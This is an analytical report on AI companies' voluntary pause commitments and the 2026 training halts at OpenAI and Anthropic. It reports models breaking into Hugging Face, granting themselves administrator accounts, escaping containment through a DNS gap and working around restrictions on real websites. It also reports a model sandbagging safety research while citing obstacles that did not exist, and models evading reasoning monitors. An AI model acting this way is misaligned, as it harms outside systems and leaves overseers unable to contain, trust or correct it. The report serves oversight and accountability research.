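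OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Outsiders can check this more easily than Anthropic's arrangement, because OpenAI's duty stands until the company publicly invokes an exception, whereas Anthropic's begins only once Anthropic has decided that a favourable situation exists. OpenAI did not invoke the exception in its August and September statements on Astra.

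### Promises made together

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, jointly agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. As written, this is a stronger commitment to pause than either company's own 2026 text. But each company sets its own thresholds, so a company that rewrites its framework also changes much of what it promised in Seoul. Google DeepMind first published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The 2024 and 2025 versions tied safeguards to capability levels and included a hold on development as one possible response.

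A newer joint promise relates more closely to the July incidents. On September 29, 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk of xAI signed a two-page accord at the White House. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The companies are to ensure that their models do not hack into or access systems in unintended ways, and to fix the problems their checks find. None of the four layers includes a halt to training while the companies make these fixes. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and spoke of a committee of about ten people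 to oversee it.

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to cross a common limit until their means of understanding and monitoring AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. The limit would be set partly by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On OpenAI's own test data, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics, and the company expects further large changes in ability between about 0.68 and 0.70.

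A shared perplexity threshold with a stated condition for moving past it would leave less room for argument than a word like "Critical". But perplexity depends on the test data, which differs between companies, and reasoning at length makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. Pachocki acknowledged both problems. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no sign that any other developer had agreed to his proposal.

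### What happens after an incident

OpenAI has a written plan for incidents in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document from 2026, written to meet Californian and European legal requirements. Staff are to assess an incident's severity, investigate its cause, contain it, fix the underlying problem and, where the law requires, report it. The plan has no step for suspending training, but it does not forbid doing so.

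The Preparedness Framework anticipates the kind of failure that occurred in July. In its entry on High cybersecurity capability, OpenAI warns that a model able to get past sandboxes or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. The framework therefore requires safeguards before large-scale internal use. An incident might lead to a halt indirectly, by showing that a model is more capable than its tests suggested, but the August pause did not come about that way. The models in the Hugging Face break-in did not include Astra. OpenAI described the safeguards it announced that month as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although it said the incident had made them more urgent.

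The closest thing to an incident trigger is OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious monitoring alerts, set out in a blog post as part of its "current implementation". The rule applies to single activities rather than to training in general.

An incident would have one advantage over a capability threshold as a trigger for a pause. A developer runs and interprets its own tests for dangerous capabilities, and outsiders see only what it publishes, whereas a break-in has a victim who can disclose it. Hugging Face had already made the July intrusion public when OpenAI admitted its part, so OpenAI could not easily have denied that something had happened. As with near-misses, it is difficult to decide which incidents are serious enough. A developer could limit the trigger to confirmed cases of its own models accessing an outside system, and halt only the runs that use the same infrastructure until an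 outside party has checked the repair.

The two frameworks compare as follows on the points that decide whether a written rule can bind its author.

| Question | Anthropic, February 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What requires a halt or delay? | A highly capable model, if Anthropic has a clear lead or all competitors with such models are demonstrably safe | A Critical capability in any of three areas |
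| Does a security incident require one? | No | No |
| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on what rivals are doing | The chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision |
| Who can change the text? | The board, after consulting the trust | The chief executive or a delegate, by the same process |
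| How much notice must it give? | None; it must publish the new text by the day it takes effect | None |
| When can work restart? | When Anthropic has a strong argument that risk is contained, no longer believes it has a significant lead, or has matched its competitors' precautions, depending on the case | When OpenAI has specified safeguards that it judges sufficient |

OpenAI's advisory group is a limited check on the company's leadership, which appoints its members for one-year terms and can decide without it. OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster". The lack of advance notice of changes is a more serious weakness. Under either framework, a company could discover that a model had reached a threshold, amend the rule and carry on training without breaking its written policy. OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days after a material change to its Frontier Governance Framework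 to publish an explanation.

### How companies kept their word

Anthropic reviewed its compliance in October 2024, after a year under its first policy, and publicly reported four shortcomings. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced some of the policy's autonomy tests without amending the policy. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and in one area the tests were not designed to show the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk.

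These are small lapses, and few companies would have volunteered them. But the company also changed most of the rules it had failed to meet. It extended the three-month interval to six months, clarified the rule about changing tests, and noted in the new policy that its methods could not yet measure the safety margin with confidence. It also concluded that the policy needed more flexibility. Each change was defensible, since rushed tests can be worse than late ones. Together, the changes show how a company can improve its compliance record without changing much of what it does.

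In its policy, Anthropic promises to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it followed the main procedures. The reviewer will not assess whether the resulting decisions were safe. The company also keeps a public archive of the goals in its safety roadmap. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic completed one of them, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, on October 6, almost three months early. Such goals are easier to verify than a promise to stop, because the company can point to something it built.

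Companies can scale back promises faster when they make them outside a framework. On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluation organizations that give each one the internal resources its assessment needs. thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this fell short of the pledge, and that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning Altman's pledge. The agreements cover only a first phase, so OpenAI may yet widen the access. Even so, OpenAI let the evaluators in without being forced to, which is worth something.

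### Can a rule its author can rewrite be a promise?

The February revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy convinced many outsiders that a voluntary promise to pause cannot be believed without outside enforcement. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the blog thezvi, reports that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now give no weight to safety promises from any AI company. Withdrawing the promise also fits Kydland and Prescott's account, in which people act on a promise before the promiser goes back on it. GovAI notes that frameworks of this kind had become a foundation for the Californian, New York and European rules on frontier AI.

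The case for revision is that nobody in 2023 knew which abilities would prove dangerous or how to measure them. A company that could never change its rules would have had to keep following thresholds it had come to think were misplaced. For example, if Anthropic had kept its early threshold for self-copying models, it might have spent its security effort on a danger that had not yet arrived. Predefined tests also go out of date as models improve, so a rule that relies on them can miss new risks.

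This justifies changing a rule when its author has learned something about the danger, but not dropping it because it has become burdensome. The February revision partly met this test, because Anthropic had found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models. But Anthropic's main stated reason for giving up the unilateral pause was its competitors' behaviour. Competition was not new, and a pause pledge matters most when rivals are pressing ahead.

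The timing also invites suspicion. On February 10, two weeks before the revision, Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed an important threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing it would have required the company to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. The timing is weak evidence of a motive, because Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway. It also withdrew the pledge openly and, by its own account, before the situation it feared had arisen. Keeping a pledge on paper that it could not honor, then quietly breaking it, would have done more damage.

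A developer could leave itself room to revise its rules as it learns more, while making it harder to escape them. It could apply any looser rule only to models whose training had not yet begun, or publish the change some months before it took effect. It could also let itself tighten a rule alone but require an outside body's consent to loosen it. Anthropic has taken a small step in this direction by saying it will try not to weaken its roadmap goals merely because it cannot meet them. Neither company has adopted any of the stronger restrictions for its rules on training.

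OpenAI's experience in August shows that a rule can have some effect without outside enforcement. The company had planned to replace the rule's text and could have done so within a day, yet it acted on the Critical clause as it stood, at least in part. It is hard to know how much the clause influenced the decision, because OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra less than three weeks after disclosing the Hugging Face break-in, when it had strong reasons to slow down regardless of what it had written in 2025.

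## The training halts of 2026

OpenAI's partial halt in August under its Critical clause was one of several in 2026, and no published rule required the others. Outsiders learned of many of them only when they were over or nearly over. In those cases outsiders had no promise to assess in advance, and could only ask whether the work had really stopped, for how long, and whether the company had good reason to resume it.

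### A restart that failed within a day

The first halt of the summer was brief. On July 5, after models had crashed the internal package service they were using to exchange notes, OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the models' credentials and blocked the flaw that had given them administrator rights. Engineers had a rebuilt service running the next day, and three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. Shortly after midnight UTC on July 8, models were back on the open internet, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed within days.

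The staff had repaired the faults they found but had missed others, partly because the people in charge of the repair did not know that the models were cooperating. Requiring specific, named repairs before a restart is attractive because outsiders can check them, but OpenAI could have met such a condition on July 7.

### Stopping the models responsible

After the alert of July 19, OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs and then blocked the test from running at all. It cut its research sandboxes off from outside networks and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created for themselves. It also halted inference for any frontier model in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI mentioned only strict controls it had imposed "at the cost of research velocity".

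OpenAI lifted the inference halt in stages. It restored a more limited way of running code "fairly quickly" and then decided workload by workload what could resume. On August 26, some research was still restarting slowly.

OpenAI needed ten days from the first alert to shut down the model behind the break-in and the rest of its family, even though its staff had full access to the company's systems and every reason to finish the job. By July 23 staff had reported that every workload in the family was shut down and had locked away the weights. On July 25 OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to the model and its derivatives. On July 29 it shut down one more checkpoint from the family, a little-used one it had missed. If OpenAI had announced on July 23 that the whole family was shut down, it would have believed the announcement, but the announcement would have been false.

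### The two-week pause in reinforcement learning

On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Staff used the time to harden the research environments, attack them to find weaknesses and extend monitoring. The Insider's Russian-language *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами* reports that OpenAI would not tell the Guardian when the slowdown had begun or when the normal pace would return. Mia Glaese, a head of safety at OpenAI, told another outlet that things were very far from back to normal.

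OpenAI's wording gives rough dates for the pause. The company described it as finished, so it must have begun by August 4. It also came after the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI traced to its own models on July 20. The pause therefore began between July 20 and August 4 and ended between August 3 and August 18. On this reading, OpenAI's finding about Astra on the night of August 6 came too late to have caused the pause, although the company cited both the incident and the finding as reasons for the wider slowdown. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) was less clear about the timing, reporting that OpenAI "would pause" some training, as if the halt had not yet begun.

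In early August, probably during the pause, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told the Black Hat security conference that the company had begun "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported. But nobody outside the company knew of the two-week pause until it was over and could no longer be observed. A company that reports a pause only afterwards cannot be caught restarting early. The main reason to believe OpenAI is that the researchers whose runs it stopped would have known if the claim was false.

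The scope of the pause is also vague. OpenAI later described it as covering "certain frontier training (including certain training for Astra)", without saying how many runs that meant or what share of its computing power they used. None of its August posts mentions a halt to pretraining. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, and that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety concerns. Heath (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had "paused frontier training efforts", which suggests a broader pause than OpenAI had described.

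### Astra and the run held until August 28

The Astra halt is better documented because OpenAI announced it within a day of reaching its conclusion. The halt, on August 7, covered only work that did not meet OpenAI's new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the weights. OpenAI also extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. On August 18 a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to secure environments, with priority given to safety and alignment research.

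OpenAI also held back its largest planned RL run, but its descriptions of the run do not quite match. In August it called the run "planned" and "on hold", which suggests that the run had not begun. On September 1 it wrote that it had "restarted" a large, previously paused run on August 28. If the run had not begun, the length of the delay depends on a starting date that OpenAI never published. The public record establishes only the ten days from August 18 to August 28. If OpenAI stopped the run as soon as it linked its models to Hugging Face, the hold lasted 39 days.

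OpenAI wrote of "great cost" and delays to research but gave no figures for either. Experts told Fortune that the computing power the company used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, a small sum for a company of its size. The idle time and the engineers' work must have cost more, but outsiders cannot estimate how much. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on September 1.

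### The 30-minute rule

One of the summer's changes, broader monitoring, was meant to continue after the halt. Before July, OpenAI monitored the work it considered riskiest, mainly frontier RL runs and its own staff's use of models as agents. It did not monitor the evaluations that led to the break-in. The new system covers all RL and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it covers all use that involves tools.

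The system's first detectors, called activation classifiers, inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which read the model's reasoning and the sequence of its actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system picking up a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm.

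The rule reverses the burden of proof. On June 27, on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue after tracing the alert to models using the package service to get around the network. Under the new rule, they would probably have paused the run, because the alert was correct. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

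Under the rule, however, activity could continue for an hour after the system notices it, and a person still has to act. Nolan described the pause as automatic, but in August OpenAI was still building a way to end an evaluation when nobody answered the page. It was also developing tools to halt evaluations across the company "quickly and conclusively".

The monitoring overhead of roughly 20% varies widely between workloads and applies only to the inference compute that OpenAI monitors, not to the total cost of training. A two-week pause is a one-time expense, but monitoring adds an expense to every run, so a developer trying to catch up with a rival would always have a reason to cut it.

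### The evidence for restarting

On August 26 OpenAI wrote that its largest run would stay on hold while smaller runs produced more evidence of alignment. It restarted the run two days later. OpenAI explained on September 1 that its new safety and security requirements were by then in place. It did not publish the thresholds or name the person who approved the restart.

The results OpenAI published that day mostly supported the release of Astra. The most relevant test was modelled on the July incident. OpenAI added decoys, known as honeypots, to the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately. In a second test, an automated reviewer refused the model permission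 to do something, and Astra never tried to get round the refusal.

These results suggest that alignment training had reduced the conduct behind the July break-in, but they provide little evidence about containment, the other half of the problem. OpenAI listed many new controls, such as virtual machines for risky code and two independent layers of network isolation. Results from its own attempts to break these controls would have been the most direct evidence that a large run could safely resume, but OpenAI gave none.

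Tests by the UK's AISI ranked the two models differently. Before Astra's release, AISI ran it through simulated cybersecurity exercises without OpenAI's usual safeguards. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra carried out an unauthorized supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds and then took it anyway. AISI cautioned that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation, but the same caution applies to OpenAI's honeypots.

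*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that one would expect results like these if safety training had removed particular bad behaviours but not their common cause. That is plausible, although the two tests also differed in their tasks and instructions. A developer that trains against the last incident and then tests for it should expect a good score, so a test that the training team had not seen would be better evidence for deciding whether to restart.

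### A fault the monitors mostly missed

On November 4 OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, about the same model. Staff using Astra for safety research had found it abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. Researchers then gave it pairs of matching coding tasks, presenting one of each pair as safety research and the other as capabilities work. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other, according to passages thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed no such gap.

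OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was following a plan, and thought the simplest explanation was excessive caution. The gap was close to zero early in Astra's RL and grew to six percentage points, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. A company could therefore seal its sandboxes perfectly, restart RL and still train a different kind of fault into its model.

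OpenAI first noticed the problem on August 20, eight days before it restarted its largest run and twelve days before it called Astra its "most aligned model to date". By then it may have had little more than complaints from a few researchers, which are a poor basis for stopping a run. But its September 1 post, which promised openness about the remaining risks, did not mention the complaints.

In most of the sessions where Astra underperformed, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do less, and the monitors did not flag it. They might still catch a break-in, which takes many visible steps, and OpenAI's retrospective tests suggest that they would. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* had already reported that models of this class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, at least when testers told them to. OpenAI also wrote, in a passage quoted by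 Transformer, that if Astra tried to hide its true ability, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

This matters most for restarts when a developer uses its models to check its safeguards. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon and was building tools that use them to attack its own research environments. A model that quietly puts less effort into such work will find fewer flaws, making the sandbox look safer than it is. There is no evidence that this happened in August. Searching for flaws may not raise the same doubts in a model as the tasks that troubled Astra, one of which involved training another model to evade its monitors. But when a restart depends on a model having found no flaws, the developer should also check that the model searched properly, for example by planting flaws it ought to find.

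### OpenAI's second halt

On September 20, 23 days after the large run restarted, an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment. It had found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). TechSpot also reported that the kill switch had failed. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had described its plans for stopping evaluations quickly.

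About a week later, the public heard that OpenAI had halted training again. The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) linked the decision to mounting reports of AI agents going rogue, and KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* pointed to agents that had probed government websites. This halt seems to have been broader than the first. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026) says it covered all training, evaluation and tool use on the company's top models since September 20. SnipVote publishes AI-written summaries of other outlets' stories, so the exact scope is uncertain.

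OpenAI said it would resume only after adding safeguards, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report's *OpenAI приостановила обучение наиболее эффективных ИИ-моделей* (2026), which relayed the news from Axios. This was a promise about the future, whereas in August OpenAI had reported its two-week pause after it had ended. Nobody outside the company could tell which safeguards would be enough. According to the same story, OpenAI and Anthropic staff were working through tens of thousands of recent incidents, many of them undisclosed. With a backlog that large, a company could justify almost any restart date by choosing which incidents to treat as urgent.

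The September reports give no end date for the halt. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reviews the model based on its published safety documentation. The release shows that development had progressed, but not when training restarted, because much of a model's training may be done before a halt.

In September OpenAI had also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been expected in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short in staying within its authorized scope and in accurately telling users what it had done. The decision concerned the model's release, and ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* noted that OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally.

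The implications of the September escape for the August restart depend on where it happened. If the model was running under the new requirements, they failed within a month. If it was in an environment that OpenAI had not yet upgraded, the company had resumed its largest run before finishing the repair elsewhere. Neither possibility reflects well on the decision to restart, though the halt came quickly, whereas in June OpenAI's staff had let a suspicious run continue.

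### Anthropic's halts before July

Anthropic had begun interrupting its own work months before any of its models was known to have attacked a real company. In February it rolled back Mythos Preview, losing three days of training. In April it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month to deal with a larger problem. It was producing new environments faster than it could vet them, and it had discovered that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

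During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for faults ranging from rewards a model could cheat to broken tasks. It required each one to be repaired and recertified before it could enter another run. This is the most exact restart condition either company described in 2026, because it applied to one environment at a time and could be checked against a specification. It still depended on human judgment, and Anthropic later found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed genuine warnings as false alarms, leaving flawed environments in training.

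In April, Anthropic also reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, rotated some researchers out of pretraining and RL, and stopped work on most new product features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer. The company did not call this a pause, but taking researchers away from pretraining and RL can slow a model's development as surely as stopping a training run.

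### Anthropic's pause after July

After finding its own break-ins, Anthropic suspended outside parties' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal tests. It resumed both with new protections, including a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must now confirm that a sandbox is sealed, state in the prompt what is off limits, and check that each exercise has a solution, because models tend to look elsewhere when a task is impossible.

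Anthropic also paused its higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models for several weeks. It needed a different version of the classifier there, because a model that is blocked during training might learn how to avoid detection, whereas blocking an escape in an evaluation only ends the test. Anthropic modified the classifier to remove that incentive. By August 31 most RL had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for a manual review and others for an updated classifier. Anthropic did not give the dates of the pause or the number of environments it covered.

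On August 19, Axios reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic's own pause was almost certainly under way that day or had only just ended, since Anthropic had disclosed its incidents on July 30 and the pause lasted several weeks and was largely over by August 31. Anyone following the news on August 19 would have concluded that OpenAI had stopped some of its training and Anthropic had not.

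The two statements can be reconciled. OpenAI had stopped RL on whole models, while Anthropic withdrew some environments and trained on the rest, so Anthropic may not have considered its measure the same kind of pause. It told Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, that it wanted time for real-time monitoring and stronger sandboxes. But readers in August could not have known this, so Anthropic's public remarks were a poor guide to whether it was training, even though it was being more cautious than it let on.

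On October 9, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The August repairs had concentrated on cybersecurity tests and high-risk training, but this problem also affected ordinary evaluations and the company's everyday use of its models.

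### A delay that no incident caused

The pretraining delay that Amodei announced on November 30 differs from all of these because, by his account, no incident prompted it. He said it would last six weeks or more, and its main purposes are to secure the model weights and improve the quality of alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Anthropic's delay in November was more impressive than the summer's halts in one respect. Those halts followed public embarrassment, and a company whose models have broken into systems has its own reasons to stop. Anthropic had no such emergency in November, yet it delayed pretraining, the stage that contributes most to a new model's general ability. In the summer, both companies had focused their halts on RL, and neither had announced a halt to pretraining.

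The delay is also harder to check. The Hugging Face break-in had a victim, a date and a known technical cause, so outsiders could ask whether OpenAI had fixed the cause. A proactive delay follows no such incident, and to outsiders it looks much like an ordinary engineering delay. The best sign that the date moved is the mention in Anthropic's share prospectus.

Amodei also announced a more clearly defined measure. After training each model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. The wait has a fixed length and a definite starting point, but Anthropic decides which models qualify and calls the rule experimental.

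### Google, Meta and the other developers

By mid-August every major AI lab had reported a cyber incident, according to Axios. But OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers known to have paused training by early September, when Nolan counted Anthropic as the second. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with an acceleration at Meta, whose model had also broken into another company's systems during a test. In September Google confirmed that its models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, The Indian Express reported.

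There is a respectable argument for not stopping in such cases, since a developer can close an open internet connection at a contractor without pausing its training runs. ABC News noted in August that OpenAI's was the only incident so far in which a model had escaped a closed test. In the others, someone had given the model internet access, on purpose or by mistake. ITPro has linked misconfigurations behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to a single outside testing firm, Irregular.

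Anthropic had the same kind of fault and still paused some of its training, because it had concluded that its models' willingness to do harm was also to blame. Meta and Google could have reached the same conclusion about their models. They may also have paused some training without announcing it, as Anthropic did for several weeks, so their silence is only weak evidence that their training continued.

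### The halts side by side

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. He also thought the companies had not yet used the extra time to build serious preventive controls. The September escape at OpenAI supports his view of the controls, and the record of the pauses' dates and conditions supports his criticism of ad hoc decisions. METR agreed to review both companies' summer incidents, but its review covered what the models had done, not whether training had stopped.

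| Halt | Trigger | Scope | Length | Disclosed | Restart condition | Outside check on the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Signs of reward hacking | One RL run, returned to an earlier checkpoint | Three days of training lost | In the August 31 post | Changed environments | None reported |
| Anthropic, April | Faulty RL environments | Changes to environments; training could continue | About a month | In the August 31 post | Repair and a new certificate for each environment | None reported |
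| OpenAI, July | Hugging Face break-in | Inference with code or internet tools in research clusters | No single end; some work still stopped on August 26 | August 18 | Case-by-case clearance | None reported |
| OpenAI, July or August | Hugging Face break-in | RL on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks; dates unpublished | August 18 | Hardened environments and wider monitoring | None reported |
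| OpenAI, August 7 | Possible Critical capability in Astra | Astra work below the new security standard | Varied; much still stopped on August 18 | August 7 | Meeting the standard | None reported |
| OpenAI, until August 28 | Hugging Face break-in and Astra | Largest planned RL run | At least ten days | August 18 | New requirements and evidence of alignment, judged by OpenAI | None reported |
| Anthropic, summer | Break-ins during tests | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks; some still stopped on August 31 | August 31 | A new classifier or a manual review | None reported |
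| OpenAI, September 20 | Escape from a training environment | Training of the most capable models | End date not given in September | About September 26 | Additional safeguards | None reported |
| Anthropic, October | Unintended actions on real websites | Live internet access in internal evaluations | No end date given | October 9 | None given | None reported |
| Anthropic, November | No incident | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | November 30 | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress on safety | A mention in the share prospectus |

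## Whether outsiders can tell that training has stopped

METR, the nonprofit evaluator that Anthropic later invited in, lists at least eight reviews of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and safety practices that it published between March and November 2026. It did not set out in any of them to establish whether a training halt had happened. To do that, it would have needed to know when the work was due to start, whether it had stopped and when it resumed, and developers keep all of this private.

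Developers have ordinary commercial reasons to keep the start of training private, since a start date helps rivals guess a release date. From outside, a data centre that is pretraining a model looks much like one that is answering customers' questions. Chips freed by a pause can also be used for other work. During its November delay Anthropic carried on research and development at a smaller scale, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*, and customers went on using its products. Electricity use might therefore stay the same even during an honest pause.

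A partial halt is even harder to check. OpenAI continued smaller training runs during the two-week pause it announced in August, so a visitor who saw training in its clusters could not have concluded that it had broken its commitment. The visitor would also have needed a list of the runs that were supposed to stop, which OpenAI never published.

### The dispute over the November delay

The critic at Tech Trenches argues that nobody could audit Anthropic's delay, because the company is the only source for the dates. The same objection applies to the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to build its successors. Alignment, security and safety work are exempt, and Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt and which is capabilities research. Amodei wrote that an outside evaluator could judge that distinction, but he did not say that anyone checks the 14 days or logs which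 jobs used the new model.

Tech Trenches also points out that Anthropic kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. This is a weaker point, because a model released in November finished pretraining well before then, and a delay to the next pretraining run would affect releases only months later.

The share prospectus is the best reply to the critics. Anthropic filed it on October 26, five weeks before Amodei's essay, and wrote in it that the company had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. The early date makes the claim more believable, because Anthropic first disclosed the delay among the risks to investors, where it had nothing to gain by boasting. Tech Trenches instead takes the date to mean that the November announcement was old news. The critics are right, though, that the filing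 cannot show what the company's computers were doing in December.

Another reply is that Anthropic has already shown outsiders the kind of record that would settle the matter. METR spent 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's report gave the months in which three unreleased models finished training: July, August to September, and September to October. So at least one run was completed around the time Anthropic was keeping its riskier RL environments out of training. That is consistent with Anthropic's account, in which training continued on the other environments, and it shows how little that pause delayed its models. METR could publish these dates without revealing how Anthropic built anything. However, METR finished its work before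 the November delay took effect, and it was measuring the speed of research, not checking whether Anthropic had kept a promise.

### What a statement is good for

A company's own statement is the easiest evidence to produce and the evidence it controls most completely. The statement is mainly useful because it gives other people something to contradict. "We paused some training for two weeks" is almost impossible to contradict because it doesn't specify which runs or which days. If a developer instead announced that it would start no pretraining job above a given size, on any cluster, between two dates, a single engineer or the company renting out the chips could reveal a violation. Developers could make such statements now without giving anyone access to anything.

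### Reviewers who visit

OpenAI let outside researchers onto its premises twice in connection with the summer's events. In a pilot that ran from July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site and that the researchers worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers were not free to disclose that it had done so.

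OpenAI never published the dates of its RL pause, so this exercise may or may not have overlapped with it. If it did, two outsiders with access to internal code and to some technical staff were working during the pause. Their assessment and published findings concerned the monitoring system as it stood up to July 21. Adding a question about which runs had stopped would have taken little extra work.

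For the second review, two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent a total of six days on site investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They focused on July 7 to 13, according to METR's statement, reposted by beSpacific (2026). The review did not cover the earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. It was therefore not the reviewers' job to judge whether training could safely resume.

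Some outside reviews assess a company's documents. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February risk report about the danger from models that automate research. Because this kind of review tests a written argument, a company that claimed to have paused could pass it while still training.

METR's 11-week investigation went much deeper. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, reproduces METR's list of what it saw, which includes scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with staff. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and say which conclusions depended on the missing material.

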